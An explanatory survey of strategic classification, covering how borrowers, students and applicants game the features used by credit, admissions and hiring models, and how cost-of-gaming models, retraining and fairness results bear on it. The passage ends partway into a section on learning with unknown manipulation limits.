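# Measuring the Cost of Gaming the Features a Predictive Model Relies On

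## Decision rules, gamed inputs and what the cost of gaming means

Many lenders, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a payment. The model takes in recorded facts about a person and predicts something the organisation cannot see directly, such as whether that person will repay. People who find out which facts affect the prediction have a reason to change them. The cost of gaming is, roughly, what a person must give up to change these facts without becoming a better borrower or worker. An organisation that knew this cost for each of its inputs could predict which would become unreliable once money depended on them.

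Lending by phone shows the problem. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* notes that few people in developing countries have a conventional credit score. Lenders therefore look for other signs that a borrower will repay. Context, the news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, counted more than 120 digital lenders in Kenya. Their apps scan contacts, mobile-money transactions and web history, and lend 500 to 50,000 shillings within minutes. One of these lenders, Tala, considers people better risks if they often call their mother and save their contacts under both a first and a last name, according to How We Made It In Africa's *How calling your mother can help you get a micro-loan in Kenya*.

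Anyone can change the behavior a model relies on, such as how often they call their mother. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) quotes a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who studied one digital lender's approvals for several months. He used 30 SIM cards to generate data, worked out the lender's algorithm from the results, took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

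The lender's formula is a decision rule, which turns a person's recorded features, such as the number of calls made in a week, into a decision, such as the size of a loan. The target trait is what the lender wants to know, here whether the applicant will repay. The label is the recorded value of that trait for the past borrowers from whose data the lender learned the rule. A feature's natural behaviour is the value it would take if no decision depended on it. Björkegren and colleagues treat natural behaviour as the person's own ideal, so any departure from it has a cost. If making ten more calls a week were free and pleasant, the person would already be making them.

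Gaming, or manipulation, means changing a feature to get a better decision without changing the target trait. Improvement means changing a feature in a way that also changes the trait. The word "gaming" suggests wrongdoing, but the definition doesn't require it. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) note that "good" and "bad" in this context usually mean good and bad for whoever runs the system. They also cite work defending gaming as a legitimate way for people to have some control over the rules that judge them.

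### What a person gives up

The manipulation cost of a feature is the least a person must give up to change it by a given amount while the target trait stays fixed. For example, someone who wants ten more outgoing calls on record can call friends, call a second SIM card of their own, or have a relative make the calls. The manipulation cost is the cost of the cheapest method, so it can fall suddenly when someone finds a cheaper one.

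The most visible cost of gaming is money spent on things such as airtime, extra SIM cards or fake restaurant reviews. Time is often the larger cost. The fraudster with the 30 SIM cards spent months on them, and someone with a well-paid job would have given up more income in those months than someone without one. People therefore differ in gaming ability, meaning how little it costs them to change their features compared with others. A high feature value may then come from a good borrower or from a skilled gamer, and the lender cannot tell which.

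The lost value of normal behaviour is easier to overlook, because people can give it up without spending time or money. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) takes an example from the writer Virginia Eubanks. Some child-welfare agencies score families for risk, and if the score counts a family's past use of public services, parents may avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of a high score. Families that do this lose the food or housing they would otherwise have received.

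Another part of the cost is expected punishment, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. It weighs most heavily on false reporting, where the person changes only the record, such as by inventing a salary or forging a certificate. The cost also grows differently for false reporting than for a real change in behaviour. Exaggerating a salary by a lot takes about as much work as exaggerating it a little, so the cost depends mostly on how well the lender checks and what it does to liars. An app that logs calls as they happen leaves less room for false reporting. To have a hundred more calls on record, someone must make a hundred more calls, so the cost rises with the number of calls. A real change in behaviour can still be gaming if the person is no more likely to repay afterwards.

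A Kenyan fraud combined the two. As Abuya reported in *Scammers Breached National Registration Bureau to Fraudulently Register SIM Cards* (2023), detectives arrested eight men over the loss of almost 500 million shillings from Fuliza, the overdraft service of the mobile-money system M-PESA. By the detectives' account, the group registered SIM cards under fake identity numbers, which is false reporting. They then borrowed and repaid repeatedly on each card until the credit limit reached its maximum, borrowed one last time and threw the card away. The repayments were real, so the accounts showed lenders an excellent history. A repayment history is ordinarily hard to fake because the borrower has to hand over the money. Here the borrowers got most of it back in the next loan, and the false identities lowered the expected punishment, since each default fell on a person who did not exist. Gaming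 one feature can thus make it easier to game another that would be hard to game on its own.

### While the trait stays fixed

The difficult part of the definition is "while the target trait stays fixed". Studying for a test may raise both a student's score and the knowledge behind it, while memorising the format of the questions may raise only the score, and the examiner sees the same number in both cases. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who divides the ways teachers prepare classes for high-stakes tests into seven: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of such tests hope for the first three. Cheating is plainly gaming, but reallocation (moving class time towards whatever the test covers) could be gaming or real improvement, depending on what the class stopped doing.

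Kleinberg and Raghavan ask which kind of effort a given rule will bring about. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. A student with a fixed amount of effort can study, which raises both marks, or cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, the student cheats, because that raises the test mark most. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of either kind of dishonesty adds 3, so the student studies, even though cheating is no harder than before.

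This stops working if cheating and copying bring 5 points an hour instead of 3. The student can then replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left over, so no choice of weights will make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no such swap saves effort, some weighted sum of the features induces the effort the evaluator wants. If a swap does save effort, no rule that rewards higher feature values can induce that effort, however elaborate the rule is. Whether the evaluator can succeed does not depend on how much effort the student has available or on how quickly returns diminish, though the right weights do.

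So how people respond depends on how the cost of gaming compares with the cost of improving, across all the features that count. The model also assumes that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each feature and that students know the grading scheme. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) partly relaxes these assumptions by studying people who only partly understand the rule or the causal links between the features.

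Miller and colleagues address where an evaluator would get that knowledge. They work in strategic classification, the study of how to learn decision rules when the people being judged can change their features at a cost. In their example, a software company screens applicants partly on contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who learn of this contribute more. The rule has produced improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers simply tend to contribute, because then the extra contributions don't increase skill. Past data on contributions and skill could look identical in both cases.

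They define the improvement a rule brings about as the average value of the trait after people have responded, minus its average before:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to rule f] − E[Y]

Here Y is the trait. They say a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. Their main theorem is that anyone who can reliably design rules with positive I(f) must also have solved a problem of cause and effect. The proof imagines a solver which, given any population and any set of costs, either returns a rule that raises the trait or reports that none exists. For example, suppose contributions and skill are linked, but we don't know which causes which. We tell the solver that skill is the trait, that changing contributions has zero cost, and that changing anything else has a prohibitively high cost. If the solver returns a rule, contributions cause skill, and if it reports that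 none exists, skill causes contributions. Repeating this for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram.

Observational data alone cannot in general determine those directions, so any solver also needs an experiment or an assumption. The theorem assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect, which holds for a broad family of models but not all. Miller and colleagues conclude that people who try to reward improvement without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed, not that rewarding improvement is impossible.

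Gaming cannot be identified just by sorting the features into causes and symptoms of the trait and counting any change in a symptom as gaming. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample in which the rule rewards only a symptom, but people find it easier to change the symptom and a genuine cause together than to change the symptom alone, so the trait rises. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) raises the further objection that people often change what an observer can see through behavior the observer cannot see, only some of which affects the trait. A test score, for example, can rise through either studying or cheating, so calling the score itself "causal" or "non-causal" may mean nothing.

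Much of the early theory avoided these problems by assuming that the trait never changes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops that assumption, so the learner must anticipate how features will shift and how outcomes will shift as a result. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) allow for both gaming and improvement without sorting the features beforehand. They show that, with a single feature, the best cut-off for admitting people is at least as high as it would be if nobody responded, and no higher than it would be if people only gamed. A lender who treats every response as gaming may therefore set the cut-off too high. But their model assumes that the relation between features and outcomes in the old data still holds after people have responded. In the hiring example, this means assuming that someone who doubles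 their contributions becomes as skilled as the people who had contributed that much all along. That will sometimes be true, but gaming tends to break assumptions of this kind.

Suppose a school pays students for each extra point on a test, and scores rise by ten. The payment may understate the cost of gaming ten points, because the students took the least costly route to a higher score. If that route included some studying, gaining all ten points by tricks alone would have cost them at least as much and probably more, by an amount that cannot be determined from the scores. An observed response to incentives therefore measures the cost of gaming only if the underlying trait could not have changed. That is a reasonable assumption when the trait was fixed beforehand or when the incentive lasts a few days. Björkegren and colleagues paid Kenyans week by week to change how they used their phones,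 and could be fairly sure that a week of extra text messages did not much change anyone's income or education.

### Goodhart, Lucas and the usual responses

Two economists described the underlying problem in the 1970s, in the context of models of whole economies. Central banks had begun to use the money supply to guide policy, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target,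 it ceases to be a good measure." Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that these regularities can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Goodhart's law doesn't specify how fast or how far a measure will decay. Estimating that requires knowing what it costs people to change the measure.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a change of policy changes an economic model, because the model summarises people's choices and people choose in the light of the policies they face. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his version, sellers who see their own price rise cannot tell whether demand for their goods has gone up or all prices have, so they produce a little more. Inflation and output therefore rise together in the data. A government that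 keeps inflation high to exploit this gets no lasting gain, because sellers come to expect the inflation. The old model may still forecast well while policy stays the same, so Lucas argued that a good forecasting record is no evidence of what a new policy would do. Similarly, a lender's model that predicts repayment among people who had no idea their calls mattered has not been tested on people who know. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them into their confidence, but few lenders have followed this advice.

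Lenders and agencies usually drop the features they suspect, keep the rule secret, or retrain it when it goes wrong. Each of these responses assumes something about the cost of gaming, though seldom openly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight point out in an earlier version of their paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), that dropping suspect features amounts to assuming that gaming costs nothing for the dropped features and is impossibly costly for the rest. Most features lie in between, so a lender may throw away a good predictor that few people would have bothered to game.

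Secrecy makes it harder to find out what the rule rewards, but it doesn't change the price of an input such as a phone call. The fraudster in the Bloomberg story needed 30 SIM cards and a few months to learn the rule, and could then use what he had learned on as many loans as he could apply for. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that rules become known anyway, because people can watch the decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders. Secrecy is also in tension with European data-protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

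Retraining means fitting the rule again on the behaviour it has produced. This assumes that mistakes in the meantime are tolerable and that people's next response will be small enough for the new fit to remain accurate. When features are easy to game, it may not. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with three features, the most predictive of which was also the easiest to game, in a population where half the people had ten times the gaming costs of the other half. They chose the numbers to show how bad the results can get. A naive rule, fitted as if nobody would respond, had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining moved the weight to other features, and the error fell to about 1,500. The next round moved the weight back, and the error returned to about 4,200. The rule was still alternating between the two patterns after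 a thousand rounds, and at every round it looked accurate on the data used to fit it. A strategy-robust rule, fitted to predict well after people have responded, had a higher error on the training data than any of these, at 7.3, but its error in use was 6.9. To fit it, the simulated policymaker had to know the cost of gaming each feature and how widely those costs varied from person to person.

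## The mathematics of manipulation costs

A cost function assigns a cost to every change a person might make to their features. If someone's natural behaviour is x₀, then cost(x₀, x) is what they give up to show x instead. Each person chooses the x that maximises the benefit of the decision minus the cost, so we can work out their choice from the cost function and the decision rule. Theorists have used several kinds of cost function, which lead to quite different patterns of gaming.

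### Paying to cross a cut-off

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could select pupils by the number of books their parents own, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books. In the model, the school publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each family. Acceptance is worth +1 to the family and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2.

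This gives every family a fixed budget. A family moves to an accepted position if it can reach one at a cost of less than 2, and otherwise stays where it is. When the cost is proportional to distance, a family can reach any position within a certain radius. Families just short of the cut-off move up to it, families far below it stay where they are, and families above it have no reason to move. Gaming therefore produces a cluster of families at the cut-off.

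The best rule is easiest to find when costs are separable. In the simplest version, each position has a price g(x) that does not depend on how a person got there, and moving costs the difference in price:

cost(x₀, x) = max{0, g(x) − g(x₀)}

Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and getting rid of books is free. Whether a family can get in depends only on its g and the lowest g that the school accepts. The school can therefore accept every family whose g reaches some cut-off. Finding the best cut-off is a one-dimensional search, however many features there are. To admit the families whose natural g is above 10, the school sets the cut-off at 12, which each of them can reach at a cost of less than 2.

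Hardt and colleagues prove that, with separable costs and enough labelled examples, an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) explains why the problem is so easy by showing that, when costs are separable, the strategic version of the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples a learner needs, is at most 2 for any family of rules.

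Oddly, however, separable costs make at least one of the moves between any two positions free, because one position's cost, g(x), must be no higher than the other's. This problem is clearest with weighted linear costs, where g(x) = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … and αₖ is the cost of one more unit of feature k. If a call and a text each cost 1, a borrower can replace ten texts with ten calls at no cost, even if they much preferred texting.

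*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) treats these free moves as a reason not to test rules on linear costs alone. In its experiment on spam data, the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues was trained with linear costs but tested on a mixture of costs. A rule that ignored gaming was 81% accurate on ungamed data and about 54% accurate once people responded to it, where guessing would score 50%. A method that correctly anticipated the response was about 80% accurate.

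Hardt and colleagues had no measured costs for their spam test, so they set them by hand. They used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and 15 features rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. They assigned a cost of 1 to gaining followers and 0.1 to adding words. They also assigned a cost of 1 to removing a web address, because a spammer who takes out the link loses the reason for posting. They call the exact values "rather arbitrary", but their rule still beat a standard classifier when they deliberately gave it somewhat wrong costs.

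Some features change only in jumps, such as holding a certificate or having a second bank account. A graph of allowed moves describes these better than a price per unit. Each possible combination of features is a point, and a line joins two points if moving between them is worth the cost. Hardt and colleagues use such a graph to show that finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard in general, even if the school already knows who is qualified. This means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In their construction, every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5 and acceptance is worth 2, so people will make a move that costs 1.5 if it gets them accepted, but never one that costs 2.5.

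The minimum of several separable cost functions is a middle ground between separable costs and arbitrary graphs. Hardt and colleagues show that any cost function on a finite set of positions can be written this way. Such a minimum can describe people who have several methods of gaming, each with its own costs, and use whichever costs least. Their algorithm still works in this case, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of methods.

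### Quadratic costs and the response to a linear rule

Many decisions are a matter of degree, such as the size of a loan. A linear rule sets the decision at α + βx, so each extra unit of the feature is worth β to the person, wherever they start. If each extra unit also had a constant cost, people would either do nothing or game without limit. Models of linear rules therefore usually assume that the cost grows with the square of the change:

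cost = ½ · c · d²

Here d is the distance from natural behaviour and c is the cost parameter. The first extra call costs almost nothing, and each further call costs more than the one before.

Someone who moves by d gains βd and pays ½cd². One more small step brings in β and costs c·d, so the person keeps going until c·d = β, which gives

d = β / c

Suppose a lender pays 10 shillings per call and c is 2. The borrower makes five extra calls, which bring in 50 shillings and cost 25. With quadratic costs and a linear rule, the cost of gaming is always half of what it brings in.

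With several features, β becomes a list of weights, d a list of changes, and c a square table of numbers, the matrix C. Björkegren and colleagues write the cost as ½ d′Cd, which adds up ½ · cⱼₖ · dⱼ · dₖ over every pair of features, including each feature paired with itself. The net gain is β′d − ½ d′Cd. Setting its slope to zero for each feature gives one equation per feature, and together these are β = Cd. Solving for d gives the response:

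d = C⁻¹β

Each person shifts their features by C⁻¹β from their natural values, regardless of those values or the intercept α. A linear rule therefore leads everyone to change their features, not just the people near a threshold, as a cut-off does.

The diagonal entries of C are the costs of moving each feature while the others stay put. The off-diagonal entries record how moving one feature changes the cost of moving another. Take calls and texts, each with a diagonal entry of 2, and a rule that pays 1 per call and nothing for texts:

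| Off-diagonal entry | Change in calls | Change in texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 |
| +1 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| −1 | +0.67 | +0.33 |

A positive off-diagonal entry means that raising calls and texts together costs extra, perhaps because both take up time in the same evening, so people text less to make room for calls. A negative entry means that raising one makes the other less costly to raise. For example, someone who buys a second SIM card to receive calls can also use it for texts, so texts rise even though people aren't paid to send them. In both cases calls rise more than they would if the entry were zero, because adjusting texts lowers the cost of calling. A cost estimate that ignores the off-diagonal entries may therefore make a feature look harder to game than it is.

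These entries are hard to estimate because there are so many. A rule with 1,000 features has 1,000 diagonal entries and 499,500 distinct off-diagonal ones. When Björkegren and colleagues estimated C in a field experiment that paid people to change their phone use, they set the off-diagonal entries to zero.

Quadratic costs are not separable, because they assign a cost to every departure from natural behaviour. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about squared distance, although Björkegren and colleagues place their own setting in the separable class in a footnote. The quadratic form is also only an approximation. It implies that very small changes cost almost nothing, so it fits badly where a person must buy a SIM card or work out the rule before they can game it. It also fits false reporting badly, since a large lie may cost little more than a small one.

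### Comparing features measured in different units

Ranking features by their cost parameter c does not reliably show which is hardest to game, because c depends on the units of each feature. Suppose c is 0.36 for weekly talk time in minutes and 0.01 for weekly texts, with costs in shillings. Ten extra minutes then cost ½ × 0.36 × 10² = 18 shillings. If the lender records talk time in seconds, the same ten minutes are 600 seconds and must still cost 18 shillings, so c falls to 0.0001. Talk time now appears easier to game than texts, although the borrower's costs have not changed.

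Features measured in different units can be compared by the cost of moving each one by one standard deviation, the typical spread between people. That cost is ½ · c · σ², where c is the feature's cost coefficient and σ is its standard deviation, and it is the same whether talk time is measured in minutes or seconds. If talk time has a standard deviation of 50 minutes and texts have one of 100, the costs are 450 shillings and 50 shillings, so texts are much easier to game by this measure.

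A person gaming a rule does not care about standard deviations, however. They care about the score. To raise it by s through feature k alone, they must move the feature by s/βₖ, which costs

½ · cₖ · s² / βₖ²

Suppose the rule gives 4 points per minute of talk time and half a point per text. Raising the score by 100 points takes either 25 minutes of talk, which costs 112.5 shillings, or 200 texts, which cost 200 shillings. Talk time is now cheaper because the rule gives it so much weight. Doubling a feature's weight quarters the cost of using it to game the score.

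The standard-deviation measure is useful for comparing features before there is a rule. Once a rule exists, the score measure helps find its weak point. People can game a rule for less than the cost of using its cheapest single feature, because they can combine features. In this example, if the off-diagonal entries are zero, the cheapest mix of talk and texts that raises the score by 100 points costs 72 shillings. Splitting the effort lowers the cost because each additional unit of a feature costs more than the one before.

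### Why differences between people do the damage

A rule can remain accurate even when gaming has a low cost. Suppose the target trait equals natural behaviour and has a variance of 1. Without gaming, a rule with a weight of 1 and no intercept predicts the trait perfectly. If everyone games with c = 2, each person shifts their behaviour by β/c = 0.5, so every score is 0.5 too high. The lender can make the predictions perfect again by lowering the intercept by 0.5. Each person has still incurred a cost of ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 to get the same decision they would have received if nobody had gamed, and anyone who did not game would have scored 0.5 too low.

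Suppose instead that half the people have c = 1 and the other half cannot game, and that the ability to game is unrelated to the trait. The average shift at β = 1 is 0.5, as before, but half the people move by 1 and the rest by 0. Lowering the intercept by 0.5 now makes predictions 0.5 too high for the first half and 0.5 too low for the second. The squared error is 0.25, and no change to the intercept can reduce it, because the lender cannot tell which half a person belongs to.

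The lender can reduce the error by giving the feature less weight. With weight β, those who can game shift by β, which raises their scores by β². Once the intercept has taken off the average, everyone's score is wrong by β²/2 in one direction or the other, which adds β⁴/4 to the squared error. A weight below 1 also makes too little of the real differences between people, which adds (1 − β)². The total is

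error = (1 − β)² + β⁴/4

The error is smallest at β ≈ 0.77, where it is about 0.14, a little over half the error at full weight. Shrinking the weight works because the harm from gaming depends on the fourth power of the weight. A small cut reduces both how far people move and how much each unit of movement counts.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this mixing of natural behaviour and gaming ability in general, and shows that as the stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals less about what they would naturally do and more about how good they are at gaming. In the worked example, doubling the decision's value to people makes those who can game shift twice as far. The error at full weight then rises from 0.25 to 1, the same error the lender would get by ignoring the feature and giving everyone the same decision. A feature that works well for small loans may therefore be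 worthless for large ones, even if the cost of gaming it is the same.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) summarises how exposed a rule is to gaming in a single unitless number: the spread in how far people would shift a feature if the rule gave it full weight, divided by the spread in their natural behaviour. In the worked example the number is 0.5, and doubling the stakes raises it to 1. It would be zero if everyone had the same gaming ability, however easy gaming was.

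Ordinary statistical shrinkage does not account for manipulation. LASSO, a standard method, penalises large weights to stop a model from fitting noise, and it drops the features that predict least. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with two features, where the better predictor was also much easier to game. As they increased the penalty, LASSO dropped the harder-to-game feature first. The strategy-robust rule instead shifted weight towards that feature as gaming became easier.

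### When gaming ability is informative

The worked example assumes that people who are good at gaming are no better or worse on the trait. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of job-market signalling, by contrast, more able people can acquire the signal at lower cost. Frankel and Kartik use this as their benchmark for no information loss. If people higher on the trait always have lower costs, they also raise their signal further, and the observer can infer each person's level of the trait from the signal.

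Real cases usually lie in between. Suppose the half of people who can game average 0.5 standard deviations above the mean on the trait, and the other half average 0.5 below. Frankel and Kartik's formula gives a lowest achievable error of about 0.07, compared with 0.14 when ability to game and the trait are unrelated. If the two groups' positions are reversed, the lowest error rises to about 0.21. Frankel and Kartik suggest that fake reviews may fit this last case, since sellers willing to buy reviews may also skimp on the quality of their products. They expect the opposite for admissions tests, because well-off families can pay for both good schooling and test preparation.

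Frankel and Kartik find that, when gaming is a good sign, the lender should give the feature more weight only if the rule is badly exposed to gaming, with their unitless number above 0.75. In the worked example, where that number is 0.5, the best weight falls slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75. The better people are already raising their own scores, so the rule needs less weight to separate them from the rest. Björkegren and colleagues, however, say that their method tends to give the feature more weight when gaming is a good sign.

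Sometimes gaming ability is part of what the decision-maker wants. A college might value skill at preparing for tests because its own courses have tests. Frankel and Kartik show that a decision-maker who cares enough about this ability should reward the feature more strongly than they would after repeated retraining, because stronger incentives reveal more of the differences in gaming ability.

### Committing to a rule or retraining it

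A lender that repeatedly retrains the rule can settle on a weight that is not the best one. In the worked example, starting from a weight of 1, successive regressions give about 0.80, 0.86 and 0.84, and then converge to 0.85. At that point a new regression returns the same weight, so the lender has no reason to change it. The error there is 0.152, compared with 0.141 at the best weight of 0.77.

Retraining stops too early because each regression treats people's behaviour as fixed and does not account for how a lower weight would reduce gaming and so improve the data. Frankel and Kartik prove that, when the evaluator wants to know natural behaviour, the best linear rule puts less weight on the feature than any positive weight at which retraining settles. Lowering the weight slightly from such a point barely worsens the fit to current data, because the error curve is flat at its minimum, and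 the gain from reduced gaming outweighs that loss.

To keep this gain, the lender has to hold the weight at 0.77, even though a regression on the new data would give 0.87. If the lender follows the regression, gaming increases again and the gain disappears. Competition makes the lower weight harder to maintain. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that deliberately underuses credit information puts itself at a disadvantage to banks that use it fully, so they expect a competitive market to reach the same outcome as retraining. A dominant search engine or a government agency has more freedom to commit.

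The gain in the worked example is small, and when ability and trait are unrelated, the best weight is always at least about 79% of the weight that retraining reaches. But retraining can also fail to settle, as it did in the three-feature simulation by Björkegren and colleagues. The cost parameters were 1, 2 and 4 for half the people and a tenth of that for the rest. The naive rule put a weight of 3.01 on the first feature, so under the response formula the two halves shifted it by about 3 and 30, which raised their scores by about 9 and 91. The average of the squares of these increases is close to the error in the simulation, 4,198.

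After that, the first feature mostly reflected how good people were at gaming it. Retraining cut its weight almost to zero and gave weights of 2.84 to the second feature and −2.34 to the third, which people had barely touched while their weights were small. People then gamed those two instead. Since nobody was gaming the first feature any more, it looked reliable again, and the next regression restored its weight of 3.01.

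The strategy-robust rule used weights of 0.29, 0.50 and −0.01. Gaming raised scores by only about 0.2 for one half and 2.1 for the other, and a lower intercept offset the average increase. Most of the rule's error of 6.86 came from deliberately making little use of the best predictor. Björkegren and colleagues note that in other cases retraining converges, and that pooling data from earlier rounds can reduce the swings.

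*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) describes a way to commit that does not rely on the lender's self-restraint. A credit bureau sees a borrower's features and gives the lender only a score. The lender would reweight the features after the fact if it saw them, but it cannot do so from the score alone. It can still rescale the whole score, so the bureau cannot just shrink every weight. The best score underweights some features to discourage gaming and overweights others to stay correct on average. With only one feature, a linear score gives no advantage because there are no other weights to adjust.

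In a version of the model where each feature equals the borrower's quality plus independent noise, Ball finds that the score should underweight two kinds of features, relative to a regression on the gamed data: those where gaming ability varies most and, less obviously, those that track quality most closely. An accurate feature gets a large weight, which attracts gaming. Even when underweighted, it counts for more in the score than a noisier feature that people can game equally well. If the lender could commit directly, every weight in this version would be lower than in the bureau's score, and borrowers would spend less on gaming on average.

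Ball also raises a problem for lenders who rely on secrecy. Hiding the rule helps if it reduces everyone's return to gaming equally. But people may form different beliefs about a hidden rule and so respond to it differently. This adds to the variation between people that makes gamed data hard to correct.

### Groups with unequal costs

In the worked example, the lender's scores at the best weight are still about 0.3 too high for those who can game and about 0.3 too low for those who cannot. If the ability to game is correlated with wealth or race, these errors will be too. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) studies a school or lender that faces two groups, one of which always has a cost at least as high as the other's for the same change. The decision-maker knows both groups' costs but must use one rule for everyone, as is often required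 when group membership is a legally protected trait.

Suppose that applicants with a natural test score of 1,200 or more are qualified, and that coaching worth its price can add up to 100 points for group A and up to 40 for group B. A cut-off of 1,300 is right for group A, but it rejects qualified members of group B with natural scores between 1,200 and 1,260. A cut-off of 1,240 is right for group B, but it admits members of group A with natural scores as low as 1,140. Any cut-off in between leads to both mistakes. Hu and colleagues show that this pattern persists when the decision-maker picks the rule that best serves its own goals. The errors it makes are admitting unqualified people from the group with low costs and excluding qualified people from the group with high costs.

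Hu and colleagues find that subsidising coaching for group B, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the school insists on admitting every qualified member of group B, so it starts with a cut-off of 1,240. A subsidy halves group B's cost per point, which lets its members add up to 80 points, and the school responds by raising the cut-off to 1,280. The same members of group B get in. But someone with a natural score of 1,250, who used to need no coaching, must now pay for 30 points, and no member of group B pays less than before. In group A, some applicants lose their places and others need more coaching. Only the school gains, because it admits fewer unqualified people.

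Accuracy alone does not measure these losses. Hu and colleagues describe concurrent work by Milli and others, published in 2019, that measures them as "social burden", the cost people bear to get past the rule. It finds that an institution has to trade accuracy against this burden, and that strict cut-offs burden the disadvantaged group more. It assumes that people can change their features for free, to any set that makes them no more likely to be qualified. Hu and colleagues object that a student cannot raise a test score for free by accepting a worse record of activities, and cannot change last year's grades at all.

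Separable cost functions also lose their main advantage when costs differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues could get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy because a single cost function applied to everyone. Hu and colleagues show that when two groups have different cost functions but face the same decision rule, some errors remain even if the decision-maker knows both functions exactly and the standard for being qualified is the same in both groups. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) recovers an efficient algorithm for several groups with separable costs, but only when the groups' cost functions satisfy a further condition relating them to one another.

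## Learning with unknown or wrongly estimated costs

A lender can use the response formula d = C⁻¹β to predict how far people will shift their features, but only if it knows the costs in C. The data produced under a rule do not reveal those costs. Suppose a lender pays 10 shillings per weekly call, and borrowers average 25 calls. Without the payment, they might make 20 calls and have a cost parameter of 2, which gives five extra calls, or they might make 15 and have a cost parameter of 1, which gives ten extra. Both explanations fit the data equally well, which economists call an identification problem.

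| Cost parameter | Natural calls | Calls at 10 shillings | Calls at 20 shillings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 24 | 25 | 26 |

The lender can keep using the current rule without knowing which row is correct, but the rows give different predictions for every other rule. The lender can find the correct row by trying a second payment level. If raising the payment from 10 to 20 shillings raises calls from 25 to 30, the cost parameter is 10/5 = 2 and natural behaviour is 20 calls. A period without payment would give the same answer, because calls would fall to 20.

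Both comparisons assume that natural behaviour stayed the same. If the lender raised the payment in December, when people call their families more anyway, it would mistake the seasonal increase for gaming. Björkegren and colleagues avoided this problem in Kenya by assigning payments at random.

With two features, the matrix C has three unknown entries: a cost for each feature and one for their interaction. Doubling both weights produces only two observed changes, so it reveals the costs only if the interaction is zero. Otherwise the lender has to vary the weights separately. Averages also don't show how much costs differ between people, and those differences are what make gamed data hard to correct. The simplest way to measure them is to observe the same people under different payments.

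### Adjusting the rule without estimating costs

A lender can also look for a good rule by trial and error. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) study a learner who meets people one at a time. For each person, the learner publishes a linear rule, sees only the features the person chooses to show, and then finds out the true label. People's natural features and costs can differ in any way.

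The learner cannot calculate how a different rule would have performed on someone who has gamed, because that person would have responded to it differently. So the learner shifts the weights slightly in a random direction before each person arrives, then moves them in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to the resulting loss. Each step is mostly noise, but on average the steps lead towards rules with a lower loss after gaming.

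This works if the loss has no false low points where the learner could get stuck. Dong and colleagues prove that it has none when costs are convex, depend only on the size and direction of the change, and grow by a fixed factor greater than two whenever the change doubles. Quadratic costs qualify because they quadruple when the change doubles.

The guarantee limits how much the learner's total loss can exceed that of the best single rule in hindsight, allowing for how people would have responded to that rule. After n people, the excess is at most proportional to √d · n^(3/4), where d is the number of features. Halving the bound on excess loss per person therefore takes 16 times as many people. Dong and colleagues also assume that only people with the bad label game their features, as when spammers disguise their emails and honest senders do not. Their learner is given every true label, whereas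 a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### The value of seeing natural behaviour

The number of mistakes a learner must make depends heavily on whether it can see people's natural features. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) give each applicant a personal limit on how far they can move their features, and the learner does not know these limits. They assume that one of the candidate rules makes no mistakes once people have responded to it.

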